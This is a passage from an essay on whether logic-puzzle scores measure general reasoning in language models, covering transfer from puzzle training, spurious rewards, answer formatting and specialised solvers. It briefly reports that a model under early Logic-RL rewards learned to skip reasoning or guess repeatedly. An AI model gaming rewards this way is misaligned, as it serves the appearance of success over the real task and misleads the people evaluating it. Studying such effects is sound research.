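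Invariance can also fail between two models. A model trained on logic puzzles and one that wasn't could get the same score for different reasons. A test can still be useful for comparing models without being invariant between people and models, but evidence from models has to support that use.

### Do models reason like people?

Researchers can investigate whether similar processes are at work in people and models by checking whether they make similar mistakes. In a 2024 paper, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared people and several language models on three kinds of logic problem, including syllogisms and the Wason task. Like people, the models were more accurate when the content of a problem supported the correct inference. For example, they were more likely to accept a valid argument if its conclusion was believable.

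This similarity is weak evidence that people and models use the same processes. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human patterns of error without sharing the causes. Some evolutionary psychologists explain the Wason results by proposing that people evolved specialised mechanisms for detecting cheats and avoiding danger. Language models show content effects without that evolutionary history, which suggests that learning can be enough to produce them, though it doesn't prove that people acquire them in the same way.

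Lampinen and colleagues also found differences on the Wason task, where people did much worse than the large models and made different mistakes. Textbooks have explained the task for decades, so the models may have had an advantage over most of the human participants. Whatever the reason, an item that is very hard for people and much easier for models is what we would expect if the test were not invariant.

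Newer models depend much less on familiar content, at least for easy deductions. By early 2026, the best models could prove nearly all of ProofGrid's easiest problems, which consist of letters and logical symbols. Content might still affect how well they do on harder problems. Even so, failing the letters-and-numbers version of the card problem is normal for a university student but would be unusual for a leading model today.

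### "IQ tests are not for machines, yet"

The best-known argument against using human tests predates these models. In 2011 IBM's computer system Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have their systems take IQ tests instead. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that IQ tests were better than quizzes or chess for measuring machine intelligence but still unsuitable, noting that simple programs could already pass some of them.

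Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that if Detterman had responded by choosing questions that no program could answer, he would have turned the test into a CAPTCHA, like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A CAPTCHA separates people from current machines, but it isn't a good measure of intelligence, because reading distorted letters takes people almost no thought. The test's designers would also have to replace the questions whenever technology improved. The same objection applies to critics who keep looking for simple puzzles that the newest model fails.

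An IQ score measures how someone compares with other people, and psychologists judge a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's deeper objection is that "there is no normative population of machines", so the idea of an average machine makes no sense. A programmer could even build a machine that fails the questions people find easy and answers the ones they find hard.

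A test's loading on *g* in people therefore can't simply carry over to machines. Human loadings were a poor guide to what machines would find difficult. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo consider the idea that machines should find tests with low loadings easier, because those tests need less general intelligence. Arithmetic fits this pattern, since computers are good at it and its loading in people is relatively low. But programs could also do well at completing series, which has a very high loading in people, and they struggled with distorted text, which presumably has a very low one.

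Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also observe that designers of IQ tests take for granted abilities that nearly all people share. They don't include questions to check that an adult can see the page, remember the instructions or recognise a cat, because nearly everyone would get them right. A machine can lack any of these abilities and still score well. We can therefore draw broad conclusions from a person's high score partly because of what we already know about people.

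Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose universal tests, which should work for people, animals and machines of any kind. The difficulty of a question would be defined mathematically, not by a particular group's results. In Hernández-Orallo's earlier "C-test", for example, people completed sequences, and the difficulty of each sequence depended on the length of the shortest program that could generate it. People's scores correlated strongly with their scores on some IQ tests. But a simple program did slightly better than people, so a mathematical definition of difficulty was not enough to make a valid test of intelligence. In *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo continued to argue for more general tests, partly because the systems people now want to compare include swarms and hybrids.

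Part of Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's 2012 argument is out of date. They thought it unclear whether machines had a general factor, but researchers have since found strong ones among language models. These models are far more alike than the machines of 2012 were, though the set of models keeps changing.

The point about loadings has held up better. Correlations of 0.25 to 0.47 between deductive tests and general ability are typical of the human studies described above, whereas the correlations between tasks in Kearns's thesis ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Predictions based on the human figures would have been too low for some pairs of tasks and too high for others. The imagined machine that fails easy questions and answers hard ones also seems plausible now, because the best models of 2026 can help prove famous theorems but sometimes miscount coffee mugs.

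### Human theories as a starting point

Other researchers think the study of human intelligence is the best place to begin. *Defining Intelligence* proposes almost the same definition for people and machines, the maximal capacity to achieve a new goal successfully. People achieve goals through perception and thought, and artificial systems do so through computation. To measure this capacity, a tester needs new tasks, the same procedure for everyone and answers that are objectively right or wrong.

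Logic puzzles easily meet the last two conditions, but the novelty condition is very strict. Ideally, the test-taker shouldn't even know what type of question to expect. Hardly any language model could satisfy this for Knights and Knaves. Most LSAT takers couldn't satisfy it either, since LSAC itself provides practice questions. Applying the condition consistently would rule out much of the human evidence about puzzles as well as the evidence from models.

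The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that most of what psychologists know about measuring human intelligence applies directly to machines and that only a few ideas need revising. Freiesleben recommends CHC theory as a starting point for language models but accepts that their abilities may turn out to have a different structure. Under either position, researchers can borrow methods and hypotheses from psychology, but they can't assume that a correlation found in humans also holds in machines.

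Some methods from human testing should work better on models. Stanovich and West tested whether people's reasoning errors were only momentary lapses. If they were, and everyone were equally prone to them, a mistake on one task would not predict a mistake on another. Scores on several of their tasks correlated at about 0.25 to 0.40, so the errors were not purely random. But the same pattern could arise if some people are more careless than others. A tester can ask a model the same question 100 times, without the model remembering earlier attempts, and see whether it makes the mistake occasionally or consistently.

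CHC theory also predicts that deductive tests will correlate strongly with one another and with tests of induction, since all of them belong to fluid reasoning. Deductive tasks didn't fit this pattern in two early studies of AI models, one by Burnell and colleagues and one by Kearns, though both relied on older models. If newer models don't fit it either, even when they write out their reasoning, deduction will need a different place in a theory of machine abilities, and its closeness to *g* in people will be little help in interpreting a model's puzzle score.

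## Whether training on puzzles improves other skills

Several teams have trained language models on logic puzzles and found that the models also got better at mathematics, an effect psychologists call transfer. Transfer could be evidence that puzzle scores measure more than skill at puzzles, if practice strengthens an ability that puzzles and other skills share. But the training may be changing something much less interesting than reasoning, and even real transfer wouldn't show that puzzle scores are a good way to compare models.

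### How a model learns from puzzles

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, applied it to Knights and Knaves in four steps:

1. A program generates a puzzle with exactly one solution and stores the solution.
2. The model writes several answers to the puzzle, which differ because its choice of words is partly random.
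3. A checker scores each answer. An answer gains 2 points if it identifies every inhabitant correctly, loses 1.5 if it makes a mistake, and loses 2 if the checker can't find a conclusion. It also gains or loses a point for its layout.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the better answers become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The process then repeats with new puzzles. In GRPO, a common algorithm for the last step, the strength of each adjustment depends on

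(reward − average reward for this puzzle) / standard deviation of those rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a push of +1.73 and each wrong one a push of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, had this problem with some difficult logic grid puzzles. Training collapsed when they rewarded only perfect solutions, so they gave partial credit for each correct cell.

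A model can learn to solve puzzles without being shown how, because training reinforces any habit that tends to come before a right answer, whether it is careful checking or a trick. Under an early version of the *Logic-RL* rules, the model learned to skip the reasoning or guess repeatedly, so the researchers had to tighten the rules several times.

Some studies report results as pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is

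1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on one attempt has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so it can have a respectable pass@32 on problems that it nearly always gets wrong.

### From puzzles to mathematics

Xie, Gao and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven inhabitants. Its average score on Knights and Knaves rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight inhabitants, a size not included in its training, its score rose from 1% to 67%. Its scores also rose by 125% on AIME problems and by 38% on problems from the AMC, the easier contest that leads to the AIME. These last two gains are relative, so a rise from 8% to 18% would count as 125%.

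In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, zebra puzzles and Knights and Knaves, and tested it on seven sets of mathematics problems. The average score rose from 44.51% to 48.17%, which is less than 4 percentage points. They reported this as an average gain of 8.22%, a relative figure that again makes the improvement look larger.

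Most of this gain came from a few small tests. The score on questions from the 2024 Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, rose by 14 points, which accounts for over half the average improvement. The AIME score rose from 13.3% to 20%, but that is only two more correct answers out of 30. Scores on three of the seven tests fell slightly. Wong and colleagues found that the training helped most with problems of medium difficulty. That makes sense, because the model already solved 92% of the school-level problems in GSM8K, and practicing puzzles would not teach it the advanced mathematics it lacked.

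The results also varied by puzzle type. Training only on nonograms, in which solvers use number clues to fill in a picture on a grid, raised the average by 2.3 points. Training only on Knights and Knaves raised it by 1.2 points, and training only on zebra puzzles lowered it by 0.6. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that training on zebra puzzles improves mathematical skill.

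Two other studies measured how Knights and Knaves training affected a wider range of skills. Li and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the original and an "instruct" version that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 puzzles. The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

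| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 18 → 94 | 10 → 99 | 21 → 98 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 56 → 68 | 69 → 73 | 36 → 61 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70 → 60 | 83 → 74 | – |
| ZebraLogic | 0.3 → 31 | 32 → 18 | – |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | – | – | 8 → 22 |
| A mixture of 36 puzzle types | – | – | 3 → 6 |

All three models got better at mathematics, but the two tested on programming got worse at it. This decline seems avoidable. When Li and colleagues added logic grid puzzles to the training, the original model's programming score finished at 79%, higher than it started. They suspect that training on a single rigid format makes a model less flexible, and that variety prevents this.

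ByteDance Seed's *Enigmata* reports that adding puzzles to the training of a larger model, the 200-billion-parameter Seed1.5-Thinking, improved its scores on the AIME and GPQA. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), adding generated logic problems to training that included mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.0 to 3.7 points on average. Scores on AIME problems fell by 3.9 to 5.0 points when ARC-AGI tasks were added to that mixture. The researchers suggest that looking for patterns in grids may interfere with step-by-step derivation.

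### A puzzle-only experiment on harder problems

When a model is trained on puzzles mixed with other material, it is hard to tell how much the puzzles contributed. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, avoided this problem by further training OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model from outside the Qwen family, only on puzzles. They used four kinds of grid puzzle and tested the model on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level math problems.

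The model first learned to imitate correct puzzle solutions written by a much stronger DeepSeek model. Without this stage, the model being trained would have earned no rewards in reinforcement learning, because it could solve almost none of the puzzles itself. It then went through reinforcement learning, either in the ordinary form or with a bonus for correct solutions that used unusual reasoning.

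| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16% | 9.4% |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23% | 27.0% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% | 29.6% |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36% | 28.5% |

The rise from 16% to 36% is the best evidence that puzzle practice can help with hard mathematics, but the starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, and Maniparambil and colleagues chose it partly for its extensive mathematical knowledge. Nearly all of the improvement on the AIME came from imitating the DeepSeek model's puzzle solutions. These also showed how a strong reasoning model organises its work, so some of the benefit may have come from copying that approach rather than from the puzzles themselves.

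A higher pass@32 does not show that the model can now solve problems that were previously beyond it, although Maniparambil and colleagues argue that it does. If the chance of solving a problem rises from 1% to 3% per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts rises from 28% to 62%, even though the model could already solve it. The advantage of the bonus is also uncertain. With the bonus, the model solved 16 problems that the ordinary version missed, but it missed nine that the ordinary version solved. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

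### Beyond mathematics

Transfer to other kinds of task is less consistent. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, built over 100 generators for checkable problems and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one category at a time. Training on logic raised its score from 12% to 25% on a category called cognition, which involves finding patterns, and from 20% to 29% on problems about networks, but lowered its score on games from 8.4% to 7.6%. Training on games almost doubled the algebra score but slightly lowered the score on ARC-type tasks.

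These tests go beyond mathematics, but they still resemble puzzles, so they don't show that training on puzzles would help a model write a better legal argument or notice a flaw in a business plan.

Transfer fails most clearly from one puzzle to another. After Yang and colleagues trained their model on Knights and Knaves, it still solved only 6% of the mixed puzzles. *PuzzleCraft* (2025), which used picture puzzles such as jigsaws, found that training on one type didn't help with the others and could make the model worse at them. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes training a very small model separately on each of many generated tasks. The tasks it mastered transferred no better to BIG-Bench Hard than those it only partly learned, and Sudoku transferred poorly. A high score after training may therefore mean only that the model has learned the few kinds of answer the task allows.

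Training on Knights and Knaves improved the model's performance in mathematics more than on other logic puzzles. This is odd, because a stronger general capacity for deduction should have helped most with other deductive puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B-Base had seen a great deal of mathematics before the experiment but few puzzles. On this account, practice with Knights and Knaves made the model better at using the mathematics it had already learned, rather than teaching it mathematics. Training on mathematics itself raised the MATH-500 score by 25.7 points, only slightly more than the 24.2 points from Knights and Knaves.

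### Better habits

Training on puzzles may improve other skills because it teaches habits, such as checking each conclusion and backing out of dead ends, that help in both puzzles and mathematics. Xie, Gao and colleagues found that their model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 during training, as it tested more alternatives and checked its work more. Answers containing the word "verify" earned higher rewards than those without it.

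But answers containing "recheck" earned lower rewards, perhaps because the model used the word when it was already in trouble. Counting such words can't show which habits cause success. Length isn't a reliable sign of improvement either. In another of their comparisons, a model whose answers became slightly shorter improved a lot, while one whose answers kept growing didn't improve.

Maniparambil and colleagues looked for habits more systematically by training a classifier to divide written reasoning into nine types of step, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking. On the olympiad problems, the starting model checked its work 0.1 times per attempt and almost never backtracked. After imitating puzzle solutions, none of which were about mathematics, it checked 4.0 times and backtracked 0.4 times per attempt. So a model can carry habits from one subject to another.

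It is less clear that these habits produced the gains. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut backtracking by 80% and hypotheses by 70%, yet pass@32 still rose by 6 points. The model instead computed and checked in longer unbroken runs. The bonus for unusual solutions brought backtracking back, and Maniparambil and colleagues credit this with the further gain. On the 16 problems that only the bonus version solved, the recovery patterns they looked for were about eight times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones. But only three of the 24 successful attempts contained such a pattern, so these patterns can't explain most of the successes.

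### Skills the model already had

The rival explanation is that training draws out skills a model already has. The most striking evidence comes from an experiment with rewards that contained no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward and measured the change in its MATH-500 score.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
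|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (a reward at random, half the time) | 21.4 points |
| Putting the answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

Random rewards gave almost three quarters of the benefit of correct ones, and rewarding wrong answers helped more than random rewards did. The model can't have learned which methods work from such rewards, so it must have learned this earlier. With the same rewards, Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same Qwen model and a Llama model, and found a similar difference between them.

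Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards partly to a limit that GRPO puts on how much it can change an answer's probability at once. They argue that this limit favours whatever the model already does often, so the rewards don't cancel out even though good and bad answers are equally likely to earn them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can't run computer code, but it wrote code to work through mathematics problems in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without.

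Those figures suggest that the switch to code explains only part of the gain from random rewards. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, moving from 65% code to 90% would have raised the overall score by about 8 points. Even using code every time would have raised it by only 11.5 points, about half of that gain.

Random rewards may improve scores partly because of contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares this explanation with two others, GRPO's limit and the possibility that stronger models respond differently from weaker ones. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model. The studies differ in too many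 ways to settle the matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats random rewards as a useful way to reveal how much ability a model has but doesn't normally use.

This matters for the puzzle studies because most of them used Qwen models and several relied on MATH-500. The Qwen2.5-7B models that learned Knights and Knaves are closely related to the one that improved with random rewards, so a rise of 12 or 24 points on MATH-500 doesn't show that the puzzles taught the model to reason. Maniparambil and colleagues' result is more convincing because their model came from another family, though random rewards might have helped that model too.

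A good control would train two copies of a model on the same puzzles, rewarding one for correct answers and the other at random. If both improved equally at mathematics, the improvement would not have come from learning to solve the puzzles. A third copy could be rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly, because a change in formatting can be mistaken for a change in ability.

### Answers in the right place

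Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much a change in answer format can affect scores. In one example, a model answered "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning, it gave the same answer inside a box, and a scoring program that looked only for boxes counted only the boxed version as correct. On 500 school science questions, that program measured a gain of 30.6 points from training, while a program that could find answers with or without a box measured a gain of 9.8 points.

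Lyu examined how four models trained on mathematics did on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. About 82% of the gain reported by standard scoring programs came from the layout of the models' answers. For a larger model with 32 billion parameters, layout explained almost none of the gain. The 82% figure may not hold for models trained on puzzles, but some of their results look suspicious for the same reason. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 8% on GPQA before training, although guessing among four options would give 25%. It must often have failed to give an answer the program could read, and its score after training, 22%, was still below chance.

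Training on one kind of puzzle may raise a model's ZebraLogic score without making it better at deduction. Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.3% to 31% after training on Knights and Knaves, but it reached the same score after training on programming instead. The model more likely learned to give a usable answer than to deduce. The instruct version, which could already give usable answers, got worse at zebra puzzles.

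The wording around a question can have an even larger effect. After training on Knights and Knaves, the instruct version scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the prompt template used in training, but only 1.8% with Qwen's standard template. An improvement that disappears when the template changes still helps users who keep the template fixed, but it is poor evidence of a stronger general ability.

### What logic courses do for people

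In *Pragmatic versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning* (1986), Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver tested teachers' long-standing hope that formal logic would train the mind in general. They gave university students problems like Wason's four cards before and after an introductory logic course. The students hardly improved, even though the course covered the rules for "if ... then" statements that the problems depend on.

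In a separate experiment, a short lesson in the abstract rules didn't help much unless the researchers also showed students how to apply the rules to card problems. A short lesson on obligations, such as having to meet a condition before being allowed to do something, helped even without examples, but only when the new problem was about an obligation. People seemed to have trouble recognising when a logical rule applied, and the logic course gave them little practice at that.

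This resembles the failure of Knights and Knaves training to help with other puzzles. But a logic course explains rules, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model thousands of problems and immediate feedback. The students may also have already known how to check their work, and so had less to gain from learning to do it. Because of these differences, the human study is a poor guide to how much a language model will gain, though it is still a good reason not to assume that practice in one kind of deduction improves deduction in general.

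### Transfer is not validity

Puzzle scores wouldn't become a valid measure of mathematical ability even if future experiments removed every doubt about layout and random rewards and showed that training on puzzles makes models much better at mathematics. Such transfer would show only that a system improves at mathematics when it practises puzzles. For puzzle scores to be a valid way to compare systems, those with higher scores must also have more mathematical ability.

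A test can be a valid measure of general intelligence even if training on it doesn't improve other skills, and the reverse is also possible. Vocabulary tests are a good measure of general ability in people, but memorising a list of rare words won't make anyone better at geometry. For the reverse case, suppose three models score 70, 50 and 30 on puzzles and 20, 40 and 60 on mathematics, because their developers had different priorities. If each then trains on puzzles and gains 5 points in mathematics, the training has improved another skill, but the model with the best puzzle score is still the worst at mathematics.

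Training on puzzles can also make a valid puzzle test invalid. In this invented example, puzzle scores correctly rank three models by general intelligence until the developer of model A trains it heavily on puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Puzzles, before | Puzzles, after A's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (25 after training) | 20 | 95 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 80 |

Model A has gained 5 points in mathematics, so there is some transfer. But its puzzle score has risen by 75 points, and anyone who chose a model by that score would now pick the one that is worst at mathematics. Similarly, in *Logic-RL*, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 89% on Knights and Knaves after training, compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly a hundred times larger and far better at mathematics.

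Gulliksen's test for coaching is whether schoolwork improves along with the test score. When Li and colleagues trained the original Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles, its puzzle score rose by 76 points and its mathematics score by 12, while its programming score fell by 10. The training did some good, but far less than the rise in the puzzle score suggests.

Training on puzzles makes puzzle scores a less reliable guide to other skills across many models when some developers train on them more than others. Suppose puzzle scores correlate at 0.8 with mathematics scores among models that haven't practised, and practice then adds a different amount to each model's puzzle score. If those amounts vary as much as the original scores did and are unrelated to either the original scores or mathematics, the correlation falls to 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. If every developer trained equally hard, the ranking of models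 might stay the same for a while, but their scores would soon approach the maximum and the test would no longer separate them.

A tester who doesn't know how much a model has practised can compare its scores on several kinds of puzzle. Li and colleagues' instruct model solved 99% of Knights and Knaves puzzles but only 18% of zebra puzzles. The gap strongly suggests that the model had special training on Knights and Knaves, which the first score alone would not have revealed. This check becomes less useful as developers train on more kinds of puzzle.

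## Systems that solve puzzles and do nothing else

Extremely specialised training can produce a system that solves one kind of puzzle and can do nothing else. Some of these systems score close to 100%. They show what neuropsychologists call a dissociation, which means having one ability without another. Since a system with no general ability can score close to 100%, such a score can't by itself establish general ability.

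One system that solves puzzles and does nothing else is enough to refute the claim that a high score requires general ability. Among systems of a particular kind, the better puzzle solvers may still be more capable in general.

### How a program solves a zebra puzzle

A constraint solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions. Suppose three houses in a row are red, blue and green, and a cat, a dog and a zebra each live in a different one. There are four clues:

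- The red house is somewhere to the left of the green one.
- The dog lives in the blue house.
- The cat lives next door to the red house.
- The zebra doesn't live in the first house.

Each colour and each animal becomes a variable whose value is a house number. The clues become red < green, dog = blue, |cat − red| = 1 and zebra ≠ 1. Two more constraints ensure that no two colours share a house number, and no two animals do.

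The solver first eliminates impossible values. Green has to be to the right of red, so red can't be 3 and green can't be 1. The zebra can't be 1 either. Nothing else follows directly, so the solver has to search.

The solver guesses that red is 1. The cat must then be in house 2, which leaves house 3 for the zebra and house 1 for the dog. The dog lives in the blue house, so blue would also have to be 1, but red already has that number. The solver drops the guess and tries the only alternative, that red is 2, and everything else follows.

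| | After elimination | If red is 1 | If red is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Green | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Blue | 1, 2 or 3 | No value left | 1 |
| Cat | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Dog | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Zebra | 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 |

Elimination and search also work on much larger puzzles. ZebraLogic checked its puzzles with a solver, a program that could already solve every one. A defender of puzzles can fairly object that the solver needs the clues as formulas, so it skips the work of interpreting them from English, which a language model has to do.

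### A program that passed IQ tests

Even a simple program can answer some questions posed in words. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that averaged 96 on 12 IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, the program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

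The program looks for keywords, such as "number" and "sequence", to identify the type of question, then applies a rule for that type. For a number sequence, it checks whether the numbers grow by a fixed amount, by a fixed multiple or in some other common pattern. For a question that asks for letters to complete two words, it tries entries from a word list until one fits.

The average is less impressive than it looks. A person had to reformat most of the questions first. Sanghi and Dowe gave the program the average score for guessing on the types of question it couldn't handle, including comparisons such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C", which are the closest to logic puzzles. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, and it did worst on tests of language and general knowledge. Few people's scores would vary that much, so a mixture of tests would have distinguished the program from a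 person even though its average was similar to a human's.

### Small networks that learn to solve puzzles

Programmers put the skill into both of those systems, but a small neural network can learn it from examples. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, whose Sudoku version has about 5 million parameters. It trained on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, along with 1,000 shuffled versions of each. It then solved 87.4% of about 423,000 new puzzles.

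The network works with the puzzle, its current answer and a set of numbers that serve as rough notes. It updates the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer. It does this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. During training, a program compares the answer with the correct solution after each round, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has. It can correct a wrong digit later, which a language model can't do once it has written that digit in its final grid.

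Several teams have since improved on this design. *Random Recursive Models* (Mohamud and Ravanelli, 2026) applies a small pool of layers in random order. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merges the answer and the notes. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that works much like a constraint solver. The table gives the main results for each design. Researchers trained a separate copy for each benchmark. Longer runs can raise the scores further. For example, the Simpler Tiny Recursive Model reached 96.7% on Sudoku-Extreme when it ran for four times as many rounds.

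| Network | Parameters (Sudoku version) | Sudoku-Extreme | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 million | 87.4% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Random Recursive Model | 5 million | 89.2% | 47.4% | – |
| Simpler Tiny Recursive Model | 5 million | 92.1% | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Lattice Deduction Transformer | 0.8 million | 99.99% | – | – |

The Lattice Deduction Transformer keeps a list of possible digits for each of the 81 cells. At each step, the network estimates which digits to rule out. If that doesn't finish the puzzle, it picks an unfinished cell at random and fills in the likeliest digit. When it detects a contradiction, it starts again from the original puzzle. The network learned to rule out digits through training, so it can make mistakes, but in 1.27 million attempts it gave only four wrong answers. Otherwise it either solved the puzzle or stopped without an answer.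 Training took 13 minutes on one chip.

Davis and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model about a thousand times larger, on 1,000 of the puzzles. It solved none of 256 test puzzles, even with 32 tries at each. The comparison is uneven, because the language model had to write all 81 digits without intermediate steps, while the small network could make and discard many guesses. The failure is therefore better evidence about answering without intermediate steps than about language models in general. The language model scored 98.6% when only one cell was blank and 8.7% when 32 were.

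Small networks are good at zebra puzzles too. Mohamud and Ravanelli's network solved 95.5% of them, and a conventional network with about four times as many parameters solved 95.0%. Both networks had learned only zebra puzzles.

A system with a near-perfect score on a puzzle can still fail at simple cases of the same puzzle. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model only on solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly shuffled boards but failed on a board one move from the solution. Given a solved board, it made a few moves and then tried an illegal one.

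The model had learned from shuffled boards, and only about one in three million of those is within 20 moves of the solution. A test made of random boards would almost never include an easy one. Random sampling is normally a strength of generated puzzles, but here it would have hidden the problem, and a tester would have to include easy boards deliberately to find it.

ARC-AGI is harder for these systems because each task has its own rule. When Davis and colleagues adapted their network to this kind of task, it stalled at about 36%, and searching for longer didn't help because the network could no longer distinguish good guesses from bad ones. Still, the Tiny Recursive Model's 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 beat the 37.0% that Jolicoeur-Martineau lists for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a middling score on that version doesn't require general ability either. On ARC-AGI-2, the small networks in the table score at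 most 8.3%, while the best language models score over 90%. A high score there is better evidence of broad ability, at least until a small network matches it.

### General models that failed the same Sudokus

More general systems can also fail at these puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists scores of 0% on Sudoku-Extreme for DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini, taken from an earlier paper. In April 2026, Davis and colleagues gave 200 of the puzzles to each of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and none solved any. All of these models could write software and answer questions on thousands of subjects, which the small networks could not. Ranking the two groups by their Sudoku scores would put the less general systems first.

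These failures don't help critics who think that failing *simple* puzzles rules out general intelligence, because most people would struggle with Sudoku-Extreme too.

By October, newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of 50 puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44%. In many of the failures, the model gave no answer. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reached its limit of 100,000 output tokens on 14 of the 23 puzzles it failed. All three models solved at least 96% of the puzzles in an easier Sudoku variant made of hexagons.

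Davis and colleagues gave the models only a written prompt. If the models could also run code, they could probably solve nearly every puzzle, since a Sudoku solver is a standard programming exercise and the same short program works on every grid. Scores would then depend more on whether testers allowed code than on which of these models they tested.

### Valid for which systems?

Defenders of puzzles can reply that a test is valid for a particular population. A pocket calculator gets full marks in arithmetic, but arithmetic tests are still useful for schoolchildren. Likewise, a network that solves only Sudoku doesn't show that Sudoku scores are uninformative about general language models. Researchers who build these small networks also treat them as different from language models. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares its network mainly with similar ones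 because large language models are not directly comparable in training data, computing budget or outside tools.

The reply is correct about correlations, which depend on the group of systems measured. Suppose that puzzle scores and general ability scores correlate at 0.8 among 90 language models, and that both have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Now add ten solvers that score 100 on puzzles and 0 on general ability. The correlation across all 100 systems falls to 0.11, although it is still 0.8 among the language models.

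Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's view of machine testing partly supports the reply. They reject IQ tests for machines in general, but accept that a tester who knows what kind of machine is being tested can use a test designed for that kind. But the tester has to know this beforehand. If a puzzle score indicates general ability only in systems already known to be general, the test can help rank those systems, but it can't establish that any of them is general.

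The reply also requires a clear boundary between general models and specialised solvers. Li and colleagues' model, which mastered Knights and Knaves in training but did badly on zebra puzzles, blurs this boundary. It is a language model, but its Knights and Knaves score is about as informative as a specialised solver's. Tools blur the boundary further, because a general model can use a solver.

### When the model writes the program

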